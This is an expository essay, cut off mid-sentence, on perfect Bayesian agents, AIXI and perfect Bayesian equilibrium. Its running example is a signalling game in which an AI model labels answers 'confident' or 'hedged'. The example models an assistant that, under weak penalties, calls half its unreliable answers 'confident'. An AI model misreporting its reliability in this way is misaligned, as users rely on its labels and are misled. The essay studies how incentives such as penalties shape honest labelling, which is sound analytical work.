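# Perfect Bayesian agents and perfect Bayesian equilibrium: specifying an AI by its beliefs and its strategy

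## What a perfect Bayesian agent is, and what changes when others reason too

A perfect Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker. It assigns a probability to every possibility it considers, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when it gets new evidence, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No person or machine does this exactly, but statisticians, economists and AI researchers use the idea to judge real decision-makers and sometimes to design artificial ones.

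Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It applies to all the players together rather than to a single agent, and it requires their strategies and beliefs to fit one another. Most AI systems work among people and other machines that form expectations about them, so anyone who wants to specify an AI by its beliefs and its strategy will probably need both this concept and that of a perfect Bayesian agent.

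### One agent and an uncertain world

Start with the agent alone. It has a list of hypotheses about the world and a prior, which gives each hypothesis H a probability P(H) before the evidence arrives. Each hypothesis also fixes a likelihood P(E | H), the probability of seeing evidence E if H is true. Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior, the probability of H after the agent has seen E:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(E \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

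The agent also has a utility function u, which puts a number on how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers over the possible states s of the world, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates the set-up with someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. Suppose he thinks the boat is seaworthy with probability 0.8. Living on it is worth 10 to him if it is seaworthy and −50 if it isn't, and staying at home is worth 0. Living on the boat then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so he should stay at home.

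Now a surveyor offers to inspect the boat. She passes 95% of sound boats and 30% of unsound ones. The probability that the boat is sound and passes is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the total probability that it passes is 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. The posterior probability that the boat is sound, given a pass, is therefore 0.76/0.82, or about 0.93.

| Surveyor's report | Probability of the report | Probability that the boat is sound | Expected utility of buying |
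|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | −2.0 |
| Pass | 0.82 | 0.93 | 5.6 |
| Fail | 0.18 | 0.22 | −36.7 |

The agent chooses a strategy, a rule that covers every situation it might face. Here the best strategy is to buy after a pass and not to buy after a fail. Before the report arrives, that strategy is worth 0.76 × 10 − 0.06 × 50 = 4.6, so the buyer should be willing to pay up to 4.6 for the survey. The survey is valuable because it can change what he does, even if he doesn't value information for its own sake.

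### Why take this as the ideal

One of the two standard arguments starts from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed objective probabilities and derived utilities from an agent's choices between gambles. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) credits his axioms with justifying subjective priors in statistics. One of the axioms is, roughly, that if two acts lead to the same outcome in some state, that state should not affect which act the agent prefers. The theorem, as the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes results of this kind, is that for any preferences satisfying the axioms, there are a probability P and a utility u such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under P and u.

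The other argument uses bets. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, this agent will pay $1.02 for a pair of bets that together return exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money however things turn out a Dutch book.

A similar trap catches agents that update in the wrong way. In an example from Talbott (2008), *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent in effect gives E a probability of 0.2 and gives S a probability of 0.5 if E is true. But on learning E, it will raise its probability for S to 0.6, where Bayes' rule requires 0.5. A bookmaker sells the agent, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if E happens. He also buys from it, for 50 cents, a one-dollar bet on S that is called off if E doesn't happen. If E doesn't happen, the agent loses the 2 cents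 it paid for the first bet. If E happens, it makes 8 cents on the first bet but then pays 60 cents to buy back the bet it sold for 50, so it still loses 2 cents overall.

These arguments are not conclusive. An agent could decline to bet. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that the theorems about updating need substantial assumptions about which evidence the agent might receive. Many sensible people also break Savage's axioms. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability for black fits both choices, since the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. Defenders of the axioms call this a mistake, while others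 see a reasonable dislike of unknown odds.

The larger gap in both arguments, for anyone building an agent, is that they don't determine which prior it starts from or which utility it pursues. They only require its probabilities and preferences to be coherent, so an agent that is 99% sure every boat will sink on Tuesday can satisfy Savage's axioms and avoid every set of bets that guarantees a loss.

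Savage's theorem also concerns preferences, not mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* warns that the probability function P and utility function u that the theorem delivers need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. *Ideal agent*, by the research group Dovetail, similarly distinguishes a machine that behaves as if it maximised utility from an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. A specification can require such an algorithm, but observing an agent's choices alone gives evidence only that it behaves as if it maximised utility.

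### AIXI, the ideal written out in full

The most complete statement of the single-agent ideal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds it in two steps. If the agent knows the true probabilities that govern its environment, the best policy is simply the one with the highest expected total reward. If it does not know them, Hutter replaces the true probabilities with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, meaning all those that some computer program could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compresses the result into one line:

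$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program, a guess at what the environment is. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program; give it q and the agent's actions, and out come the observations o and rewards r that this environment would produce. A program ℓ(q) bits long gets weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. That is the prior. The condition under the last sum does the work of Bayes' rule, because a program that got any past observation wrong drops out and the survivors keep their relative weights. (Random environments need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.)

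The bracket is the total reward from the present step k to step m, the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima describe how the agent plans. For each action, it averages over the possible responses from the environment, assumes it will then choose the best next action, averages again, and so on to step m.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, using AIXI's own weights. Other agents will beat AIXI in particular environments.

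AIXI's prior depends on the choice of U, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Hutter therefore overstates the case when he presents AIXI as complete, in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. The usual reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so the weights differ by at most a constant factor. But a 1,000-bit interpreter allows them to differ by a factor of 2^1000, and an agent with only one lifetime may never gather enough evidence to overcome that difference.

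*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a universal prior can make AIXI follow a bad policy. For any computable policy, there is an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. A prior can put nearly all its weight on this environment and still be a legitimate universal prior, as long as it gives some weight to every other computable environment. AIXI with this prior will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Experience will not correct it, because the punishing environment and the normal one produce the same observations while the agent conforms. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that optimality of AIXI's kind is entirely subjective. That seems right, and it leaves the choice of prior to the designer.

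AIXI's utility is whatever reward arrives on its reward channel over the lifetime the designer sets, and it acts to maximise that reward. No one can run AIXI. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, which means that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action without ever indicating that it has settled. Leike later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although there are limit-computable agents that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

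### When the environment reasons back

In the earlier example, the surveyor's 30% pass rate for unsound boats was a fixed fact that the buyer could plug into Bayes' rule. Suppose instead that the seller pays her a commission worth 4 to her if the sale goes through, while passing an unsound boat costs her 1 in expected fines. She can see whether the boat is sound. She now chooses the pass rate, so the buyer's likelihoods are given by her strategy.

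If the buyer trusts a pass, she should pass every boat, since a sale brings her 4 and the fines cost only 1. A pass then gives him no information, so his probability stays at 0.8 and he should stay at home. But if he stays at home regardless, she has no reason to risk a fine and should fail the unsound boats. A pass then proves that a boat is sound, so he should trust it, which again gives her a reason to pass every boat. The buyer's right action depends on her strategy, which depends on what she believes about his strategy.

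Game theorists draw such situations as a tree. A chance move called "nature" first makes the boat sound or unsound, then the surveyor moves, and then the buyer moves. If the surveyor passes the boat, the buyer could be at either of two points in the tree, one where the boat is sound and one where it is unsound, and he cannot tell which. Those two points form an information set, and his strategy has to be the same at both.

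This circular reasoning settles at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so that no player gains by changing alone. Suppose the surveyor passes every sound boat and 80% of the unsound ones. The posterior probability that a passed boat is sound is then 0.8/0.96, or five sixths, and buying it has an expected utility of zero, the same as not buying. Suppose also that the buyer purchases a quarter of the time after a pass and never after a fail. The surveyor's expected commission for passing a boat is then 1, which offsets the fines on an unsound one, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The survey is now worth nothing to the buyer, though it was worth 4.6 when the surveyor was a mere instrument.

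The economist John Harsanyi made games of this sort tractable in three papers published in 1967 and 1968. Players who don't know each other's payoffs seem to need beliefs about payoffs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi packed each player's private information into a *type*. Nature draws all the types at the start from a distribution that everyone knows, the *common prior*, and each player sees only their own. The surveyor's type is what she has seen of the boat. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game, each type of each player maximizes its expected payoff, given the other players' strategies and the probabilities that the common prior assigns to their types.

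In a game with private information on both sides, two neighbours each gain 1 if somebody builds a footbridge. Whoever builds pays a cost that only they know, drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. Building is worthwhile only if the cost is below the chance that the other won't build. If each builds when their cost is below c, the chance that the other won't build is 1 − c/2. In equilibrium the cutoff equals this chance, so c = 1 − c/2, which gives c = 2/3. A neighbour with a cost of 0.8 therefore doesn't build, although the bridge would be worth more to them than it costs.

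A neighbour who thinks the other builds half the time will use a cut-off of 1/2, which is consistent with Bayesian rationality. Equilibrium also requires the players' expectations of one another to be correct. AIXI does not assume that such expectations are correct. It treats other agents as part of the environment it has to learn, though its hypotheses exclude other agents like itself because they are not computable.

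### Two meanings of "perfect"

A perfect Bayesian agent is perfect in the sense that it never miscalculates or runs out of time. The "perfect" in "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" has a different meaning, which comes from the economist Reinhard Selten, who noticed that a Nash equilibrium can rest on threats nobody would carry out. Suppose the seller vows to sink the boat unless the buyer pays the full asking price, and the buyer pays. Each strategy is a best response to the other, and the seller never has to carry out the threat. But if the buyer did refuse, the seller would do better to accept a little less than to sink the boat. Selten called an equilibrium perfect only if the strategies remain optimal at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

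His original test applies to subgames, parts of the tree that can stand alone as games without splitting an information set. With private information, the only subgame is often the whole game. This is true of the surveyor's game, because the buyer's information set includes nodes from both the sound and unsound branches. We can't judge whether the buyer acts well after a pass without knowing what he believes at that point. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore attaches a belief to every information set and requires each strategy to be best given that belief.

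The single-agent theory has a counterpart to Selten's demand. Leike calls a policy optimal only if it achieves the highest possible value after every history, whereas a policy that is best from the first step only has to act well after histories it can reach. But if the agent gave a history probability zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and the agent's beliefs after that history must be specified in some other way.

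## Writing down the game and checking that beliefs and strategy agree

The surveyor's equilibrium is easy to confirm because the game has two players and each moves once. Larger games need a routine that starts with a complete written description of the game, then checks that the players' beliefs follow from their strategies and that their strategies are best given those beliefs.

In a constructed example with simple payoffs, an AI assistant answers a question. The answer is reliable with probability 1/2, and the assistant knows whether it is. The assistant labels the answer "confident" or "hedged". The user sees the label but not the reliability, and either uses the answer or checks it elsewhere. She gets 1 for using a reliable answer, −2 for using an unreliable one and 0 for checking. The assistant gets 1 if she uses the answer. It also incurs a penalty k whenever it labels an unreliable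 answer "confident", even if she checks it.

This is a signalling game. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 3* of an MIT course) sets out the general version, in which a sender with private information takes an action, and a receiver who sees the action but not the information responds. The sender's action affects payoffs directly, as the label does here through the penalty. If k were 0, the labels would be "cheap talk", meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs. The user would then always check, because an assistant with an unreliable answer could copy any label that got answers used.

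### The written game

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, list everything the description must contain. The description names the players, counting nature as one, and lays out the tree of possible histories. For each point (or node) in the tree where the game continues, it states who moves and what they can do. It also gives the probabilities of nature's moves, groups the nodes into information sets, and gives every player a payoff at every ending. Konicki and colleagues also assume perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what it once knew or did.

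The assistant's game has eight endings:

| Answer | Label | Payoffs if the user uses it (assistant, user) | Payoffs if she checks (assistant, user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | "Confident" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Reliable | "Hedged" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Unreliable | "Confident" | 1 − k, −2 | −k, 0 |
| Unreliable | "Hedged" | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

The game has four information sets. The assistant has one for a reliable answer and one for an unreliable answer, and each contains a single node because the assistant knows whether its answer is reliable. The user has one for each label, and each contains two nodes, one where the answer is reliable and one where it isn't.

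### What has to agree with what

An assessment is a pair (σ, μ), where σ is a strategy for every player and μ gives each information set a probability distribution over its nodes. Lecture notes from Ohio State explain that the strategies cover only future play, so a player who can't see everything needs μ for beliefs about what has already happened.

In the assistant's game, an assessment consists of six numbers. Let $x_R$ and $x_U$ be the probabilities that the assistant says "confident" about a reliable and an unreliable answer. Let $y_C$ and $y_H$ be the probabilities that the user uses a "confident" and a "hedged" answer. Let $p_C$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities she assigns to the answer being reliable after seeing each label.

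To judge a strategy at an information set I, we need the payoff that the player expects there. Konicki and colleagues call it the believed utility:

$$U_j^B(\sigma,\mu \mid I)=\sum_{h\in I}\mu(h\mid I)\sum_{z}r(z\mid h,\sigma)\,u_j(z)$$

Here h is a node in I, and μ(h | I) is the probability player j assigns to being at h. Each z is an ending, r(z | h, σ) is the probability of reaching z from h if everyone follows σ, and $u_j(z)$ is j's payoff at z. When the user hears "confident" and uses the answer, the formula gives an expected payoff of $p_C \times 1 + (1-p_C)\times(-2) = 3p_C - 2$. Checking gives 0. She should therefore use the answer if $p_C$ is above 2/3 and check if it is below. At exactly 2/3 she is indifferent, so any mixture is a best response.

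An assessment is *sequentially rational* if no player can raise its believed utility at any of its information sets by switching strategy:

$$U_j^B(\sigma,\mu\mid I)\;\ge\;U_j^B(\sigma_j',\sigma_{-j},\mu\mid I)\quad\text{for every } \sigma_j'$$

The symbol $\sigma_{-j}$ stands for the other players' strategies, which stay fixed during the comparison, as do the beliefs μ. If the assistant secretly changes its labelling, the user goes on reading the labels as before.

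Bayes' rule supplies the other condition. Write r(h, σ) for the probability that play reaches node h, and r(I, σ) for the sum of these probabilities over the information set. Then

$$\mu(h\mid I)=\frac{r(h,\sigma)}{r(I,\sigma)}\quad\text{whenever } r(I,\sigma)>0$$

For the user this means $p_C = x_R/(x_R+x_U)$ and $p_H = (1-x_R)/(2-x_R-x_U)$, because the prior probabilities of 1/2 cancel.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an assessment that meets both conditions. Voorneveld (2015) explains in *Extensive form games* that consistency makes the beliefs sensible given the strategies, and sequential rationality makes the strategies sensible given the beliefs. Both conditions are needed because a player can respond optimally to absurd beliefs, or can hold accurate beliefs and still choose badly.

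Game theorists define perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) in different ways. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls the two conditions above "weak PBE" and notes that every other version adds to them, usually by restricting beliefs after events of probability zero. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, complains that no definition is universally accepted even though the concept is widely used. Anyone who writes "the agents play a PBE" into a specification should therefore say which version they mean. This problem doesn't arise for signalling games, which have a simple standard definition that agrees with the one given here.

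### The check, step by step

Given a candidate assessment, the check runs as follows:

1. List every information set with its nodes and the actions available there. Include the sets that the strategies never reach.
2. For each node, multiply together the probabilities of all the moves that lead to it, including nature's. Add these up within each information set. If the total is positive, divide each node's probability by it and compare the result with the stated belief. If the total is zero, Bayes' rule gives no answer, and for now any probability distribution will do.
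3. At each information set, compute the believed utility of each available action, holding everything else in the assessment fixed. If some action does better than the stated strategy, the assessment fails.

Konicki and colleagues give a three-player game that shows how step 2 works when there are more moves. The first player goes up with probability 1/3, and the second then goes left or right with equal probability. The third player moves next, without knowing which way the second player went. Each of the third player's two nodes has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The information set has probability 1/3, so the belief at each node must be 1/2.

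Step 3 checks changes to one action at a time, although sequential rationality also rules out gains from changing a whole plan. Battigalli states the principle that makes checking single actions enough, but this principle requires more than the correct beliefs on the equilibrium path that step 2 checks. A player must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule from each of its moves to the next wherever possible, even after a surprise, and must not change its beliefs about the others' private information because of its own action alone.

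To see what can go wrong otherwise, suppose a user must decide whether to open an answer and then what to do with it. Leaving it unopened is worth 0. If she opens it, she can use it, with the payoffs above, or discard it, for a payoff of -0.1. Before opening it she is certain that the answer is reliable, but the belief specified for her after opening it is that the answer is certainly unreliable. She plans not to open it, and to discard it if she does. Each part of this plan passes when tested alone, because opening the answer and then discarding it gives her -0.1 instead of 0, and once she has opened it, she expects discarding to be better than using. But by her initial belief, opening the answer and using it would gain her 1. Step 2 doesn't catch the problem, because her plan never reaches the second decision. In the labelling game each player moves only once, so testing single actions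 is enough.

Konicki and colleagues also publish the check as pseudocode, but copying it exactly can cause an error. The pseudocode compares believed utilities inside the loop over nodes, before the sum is finished, whereas their written description compares the complete utilities. For example, a user might give probability 1/2 to an answer being reliable and rightly check it. The reliable node contributes 0.5 to the value of using the answer, which is more than the 0 she gets from checking, so a program that made the comparison at that point would reject her strategy. The unreliable node then contributes −1, which brings the full value to −0.5, and her strategy passes.

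### A penalty of 1.5

Set k = 1.5 and try honest labels, with the assistant saying "confident" about reliable answers and "hedged" about unreliable ones. Bayes' rule gives $p_C = 1$ and $p_H = 0$, so the user should use "confident" answers and check "hedged" ones. That completes the assessment, and there are four deviations to test:

| Information set | Stated action | Payoff | Alternative | Payoff |
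|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, reliable answer | "Confident" | 1 | "Hedged" | 0 |
| Assistant, unreliable answer | "Hedged" | 0 | "Confident" | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| User, after "confident" | Use | 1 | Check | 0 |
| User, after "hedged" | Check | 0 | Use | −2 |

None of the alternatives does better, so this is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It is a *separating* equilibrium, in which each type of sender takes a different action, so the receiver learns the type. Each player's expected payoff is 0.5. The assistant never incurs the penalty k, but honest labels are stable only if k is at least 1, because calling an unreliable answer "confident" would get the assistant 1 − k instead of 0.

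The best-known separating equilibria come from Michael Spence's 1974 model of education, which Wolitzky works through. A worker of productivity θ gets s units of education at a cost of s/θ, and employers pay what they expect the worker to produce. Suppose productivity is either 1 or 2 and less productive workers get no education. A less productive worker who copied the others would net 2 − s instead of 1, so education deters copying only if s is at least 1. A more productive worker is willing to get any s up to 2, since 2 − s/2 is then at least 1. Any education level from 1 to 2 for the more productive workers can therefore be part of a separating equilibrium. Unlike these workers' education, an honest assistant's labels don't reduce its payoff.

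The game has another equilibrium at k = 1.5 besides honest labeling. Suppose the assistant labels every answer "hedged". The label then carries no information, so $p_H$ stays at 1/2 and the user checks. If no type would gain by deviating, this is a *pooling* equilibrium, in which all types take the same action.

An assistant with a reliable answer might want to say "confident" instead. It gets 0 from "hedged" and would get 1 from "confident" if the user then used the answer. The equilibrium holds only if she would check a "confident" answer too, and checking is best for her only if $p_C$ is at most 2/3. Bayes' rule allows any value of $p_C$ because nobody says "confident" in this equilibrium, so the assessment passes all three steps with $p_C = 0.5$.

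Both players get 0 in this equilibrium, compared with 0.5 each when the labels are honest. Because the user distrusts "confident", the assistant never says it, and she never sees evidence that could correct her. Lecture slides from Columbia on education signalling call the same pattern a self-fulfilling prophecy. Her distrust looks unreasonable, since at k = 1.5 only an assistant with a reliable answer could gain by saying "confident". Stricter rules for off-path beliefs exclude this belief for that reason.

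The assistant can't pool on "confident" instead. The user would hold a belief of 1/2 and check, so an assistant with an unreliable answer would incur the penalty and gain nothing.

### A penalty of 0.5

When k is lowered to 0.5, the separating equilibrium with honest labels no longer exists. If the user trusts "confident", the assistant gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from using that label for an unreliable answer and 0 from hedging, so it will say "confident".

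Always saying "confident" fails too, because the user would then check every answer and the assistant would lose 0.5 by overclaiming. As with the surveyor and the buyer, each player's best response gives the other a reason to switch, so in equilibrium both randomise.

A player will randomise only between actions that it expects to be equally good. Suppose the assistant always labels reliable answers "confident" and sometimes labels unreliable ones "confident" too. A "hedged" answer is then certainly unreliable, so the user checks it and the assistant gets 0. Labelling an unreliable answer "confident" gets the assistant $y_C - 0.5$ on average. These payoffs are equal only if $y_C = 1/2$, so the user must use half of the "confident" answers.

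She will do that only if she is indifferent, which requires $p_C = 2/3$. By Bayes' rule $p_C = 1/(1+x_U)$, so $x_U = 1/2$, meaning the assistant calls half of its unreliable answers "confident". Out of 100 answers, 50 are reliable and labelled "confident", 25 are unreliable and labelled "confident", and 25 are unreliable and labelled "hedged". Two thirds of the 75 "confident" answers are therefore reliable, as required. An assistant with a reliable answer gets 0.5 from "confident" and 0 from "hedged", so it also has no reason to change. Wolitzky classes an equilibrium like this, in which the signal reveals some information but not all of it, as *semi-separating*. It is also a *mixed* equilibrium, because the players randomise.

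The same derivation works for any penalty k between 0 and 1. The user's rate of use, $y_C$, equals k. The assistant's rate of overclaiming stays at 1/2 because it depends only on the user's payoffs. Increasing the penalty from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore raises the share of "confident" answers that the user accepts from 20% to 80%, but does not make the assistant more honest in equilibrium.

This assumes that users have had time to adjust. If they kept using half of the "confident" answers while the designer raised k from 0.5 to 0.6, each overclaim would lower the assistant's payoff by 0.1 on average, and it would stop overclaiming. "Confident" answers would then deserve full trust, but once users noticed and began to use all of them, the assistant would again gain by overclaiming. A test in which users' behavior is fixed could therefore make a small increase in the penalty appear to eliminate overclaiming.

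| Penalty | Equilibrium | Share of unreliable answers called "confident" | Share of "confident" answers the user uses | Expected payoffs (assistant, user) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k ≥ 1 | Separating | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0 < k < 1 | Mixed | 1/2 | k | k/2, 0 |
| Any k > 0 | Pooling on "hedged" | 0 | 0, if one ever appeared | 0, 0 |

These are the only patterns of behaviour that pass the check, except in the borderline case k = 1, where some overclaiming is also stable. None of them comes from fixing the user's beliefs first and then optimising the assistant's strategy, or the other way round. In the mixed equilibrium, the user's indifference determines the value $p_C = 2/3$, and the assistant's strategy has to produce it. Battigalli makes the general point that beliefs after the start of the game are endogenous, meaning that they are part of what has to be solved for, so a candidate equilibrium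 must be a whole assessment.

A designer who sets k therefore determines which behaviour can be stable. Moving from the mixed equilibrium at k = 0.5 to the separating one at k = 1.5 raises the assistant's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5, despite the larger penalty, because the assistant no longer incurs it and the user trusts its labels. But the pooling equilibrium exists at both settings, so a penalty of at least 1 makes an equilibrium with honest labels possible but does not guarantee that the players will reach it.

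### Common errors

One error is to compute beliefs from the wrong strategy. Suppose a designer runs the assistant with k = 1.5, records the labels, and finds that every "confident" answer is reliable. He then lowers k to 0.5 but still tells users that "confident" means certainly reliable. The assistant's best response is to call everything "confident", and users who believe the designer will use every answer. This assessment passes step 3 because every action is best given the beliefs, but it fails step 2 because the assistant's new strategy makes $p_C$ equal to 1/2. Users expect a payoff of 1 from each answer they use, but their average payoff is −0.5. The same error occurs when someone derives beliefs from the strategy the designer intended, or leaves them at the prior after a label that carries information.

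Another error is to test deviations only from the start of the game. In the pooling equilibrium, suppose the user would check a "confident" answer even though $p_C$ is 0.9. At the start of the game, she can't gain by changing this part of her strategy, because "confident" never occurs and her expected payoff is 0 either way. But at the information set after "confident", using the answer is worth 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 and checking is worth 0. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but the assessment is not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

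Numerical checks can go wrong in a similar way when an event is merely rare. Measured from the start of the game, the gain from changing one action is the gain at the information set multiplied by the probability of reaching it. If a label appears once in 10,000 answers, a mistake that lowers the user's payoff by 0.7 each time lowers her overall expected payoff by 0.00007, which a program could easily treat as rounding error. Konicki and colleagues instead record the largest gain available at any information set, whatever its probability, so their measure would show the full 0.7.

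Checking strategies only from the start of the game also fails to rule out empty threats, like the seller's vow to sink the boat. With k = 0.5 again, suppose the user can cancel the service after she uses a "confident" answer that turns out to be unreliable. Cancelling lowers her payoff and the assistant's by 1 each. If she threatens to cancel, an overclaim would get the assistant 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it labels honestly, she trusts "confident", and she never has to cancel. Neither player can gain by changing strategy at the start. The threat seems to have produced honest labels even though the penalty is too small to support them on its own.

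But once she has used a bad answer, she has already lost 2, and cancelling would raise her loss to 3. She won't cancel, and an assistant that works this out will go back to overclaiming. In the pooling equilibrium, a low enough $p_C$ could justify checking a "confident" answer, but no belief can justify cancelling here, because she already knows everything relevant and cancelling leaves her worse off.

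The threat would be credible if cancelling benefited her, for instance by sparing her later bad answers, but then the payoffs in the written game should include that benefit. If the training process or a contract applies a deduction automatically, no player has to choose to impose it, so the deduction belongs in the assistant's payoffs as part of k.

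## Setting beliefs for events that should never happen, and computing the result

The pooling equilibrium at k = 1.5, in which the assistant labels every answer "hedged", depends on $p_C$, the user's probability that a "confident" answer is reliable. Bayes' rule can't determine that probability, because the assistant never labels an answer "confident".

The choice of $p_C$ still decides what happens, because the assistant has to know how the user would respond to "confident" before it can tell whether hedging is best:

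| $p_C$ | User's best response to "confident" | Payoff to a reliable assistant that switches to "confident" | Does pooling survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Check | 0 | Yes |
| Exactly 2/3 | Check, use or mix | 0 to 1 | Only if she always checks |
| Above 2/3 | Use | 1 | No |

A belief about a label that nobody sends can therefore cost each player 0.5 per answer, the difference between honest labels and pooling.

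The problem remains in real systems. A language model gives nearly every output some positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies, but the posterior depends on the ratio of two tiny error rates. If the assistant mistakenly says "confident" about one in 1,000 reliable answers and one in 10,000 unreliable ones, $p_C$ is 10/11. If the rates are the other way round, it is 1/11. Few designers will know those rates well enough to say whether $p_C$ is above or below 2/3.

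### Rules for beliefs after a surprise

Weak PBE, defined by the two conditions in the previous section, allows any belief after an event of probability zero. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium: Consistency Conditions for Practical Definitions* (Watson, 2025) shows how permissive this can make the definition. Its example has the same payoffs for the receiver as the labelling game, so we can describe it with similar characters.

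A developer chooses a test for an answer without knowing whether the answer is reliable. The user sees which test he chose and whether the answer passed, and then uses the answer or checks it. The developer wants her to use it whether or not it is reliable. His best test passes every reliable answer and half of the unreliable ones. A pass raises the probability that the answer is reliable from 1/2 to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, which is just enough for her to use it. She uses 75% of answers under this test, compared with 50% under a perfectly accurate one.

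Weak PBE nevertheless allows an equilibrium in which the developer picks the accurate test. If he switched to the lenient one, the user would conclude from a pass that the answer was certainly unreliable. The user would then be treating the switch as evidence of something the developer didn't know himself. That belief is hard to defend, but weak PBE permits it because the lenient test is off the path.

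David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *sequential equilibrium*, from 1982, derives such beliefs from small mistakes. Take a sequence of strategies $\sigma^m$ in which every player takes every available action with positive probability, so that Bayes' rule fixes a belief $\mu^m$ at every information set. An assessment is consistent in their sense if some such sequence approaches it:

$$(\sigma,\mu)=\lim_{m\to\infty}(\sigma^m,\mu^m)$$

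Suppose the developer picks the lenient test by mistake with probability ε. He doesn't know whether the answer is reliable, so ε is the same in both cases. After a pass, the posterior probability that the answer is reliable is 0.5ε/(0.5ε + 0.25ε) = 2/3, however small ε is. The user should therefore be willing to use the answer, and this rules out the strange equilibrium.

The labelling game is different because the assistant does know whether its answer is reliable. It can make mistakes at rate $\varepsilon_R$ when the answer is reliable and at rate $\varepsilon_U$ when it is unreliable. The belief is then $p_C = \varepsilon_R/(\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_U)$, which can approach any number from 0 to 1 as both rates shrink. Equal rates give 1/2, so the pooling equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium.

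Watson notes that practitioners rarely use sequential equilibrium, partly because finding a suitable sequence of strategies is laborious in complex games. The concept also has no standard definition when players have infinitely many actions. Konicki and colleagues add that a condition stated as a limit is hard for a program to verify. They review several algorithms for computing or checking sequential equilibria and find no adequate evidence that any of them scales to large games.

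Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1991 definition of PBE avoids taking limits by restricting the kind of game. Players have independent private types, the game runs in stages, and everyone sees all the actions at the end of each stage. The definition requires that beliefs about a player's type change only because of that player's own actions. Players must also keep using Bayes' rule from one stage to the next, even after a surprise, and their beliefs about different players' types must stay independent.

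Suppose the user sees a surprising "confident" label and believes the answer is reliable with probability 1/2. The assistant then adds a citation to 90% of reliable answers and 30% of unreliable ones. If she sees a citation, Fudenberg and Tirole's rule requires her to raise that probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, so she uses the answer. Weak PBE would let her believe anything, because she is still off the equilibrium path. If there were a second assistant, the first one's surprising label could not change her belief about the second. Many games have hidden actions or correlated types, and Fudenberg and Tirole's definition does not cover them.

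Watson's own proposal, *plain consistency*, keeps the idea of independence but applies it to any game. It restricts a player's beliefs at two consecutive information sets when what she is uncertain about can be split into two parts that she regards as independent at the first set, and what she learns next is a separate fact about each part. If the fact about one part had positive probability, she must update her beliefs about that part by Bayes' rule, even if the fact about the other part had probability zero.

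In the testing example, one part is the developer's choice, and the other is nature's choice of a reliable or unreliable answer, together with the random result of the test. The developer's switch to the lenient test has probability zero, but a pass has positive probability after the switch. The user must therefore update on the pass in the ordinary way and reach 2/3. Watson proves that the developer chooses the lenient test in every equilibrium that satisfies plain consistency. The condition also works with infinitely many actions. Watson deliberately lets the analyst decide how widely to impose it, so a specification that uses plain consistency must state where it applies.

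Giacomo Bonanno's version, from 2011, replaces small probabilities with a ranking. A *plausibility order* ranks all the nodes of the game tree, and a continuation can never be more plausible than the node it follows. An assessment is consistent if some such order meets three requirements:

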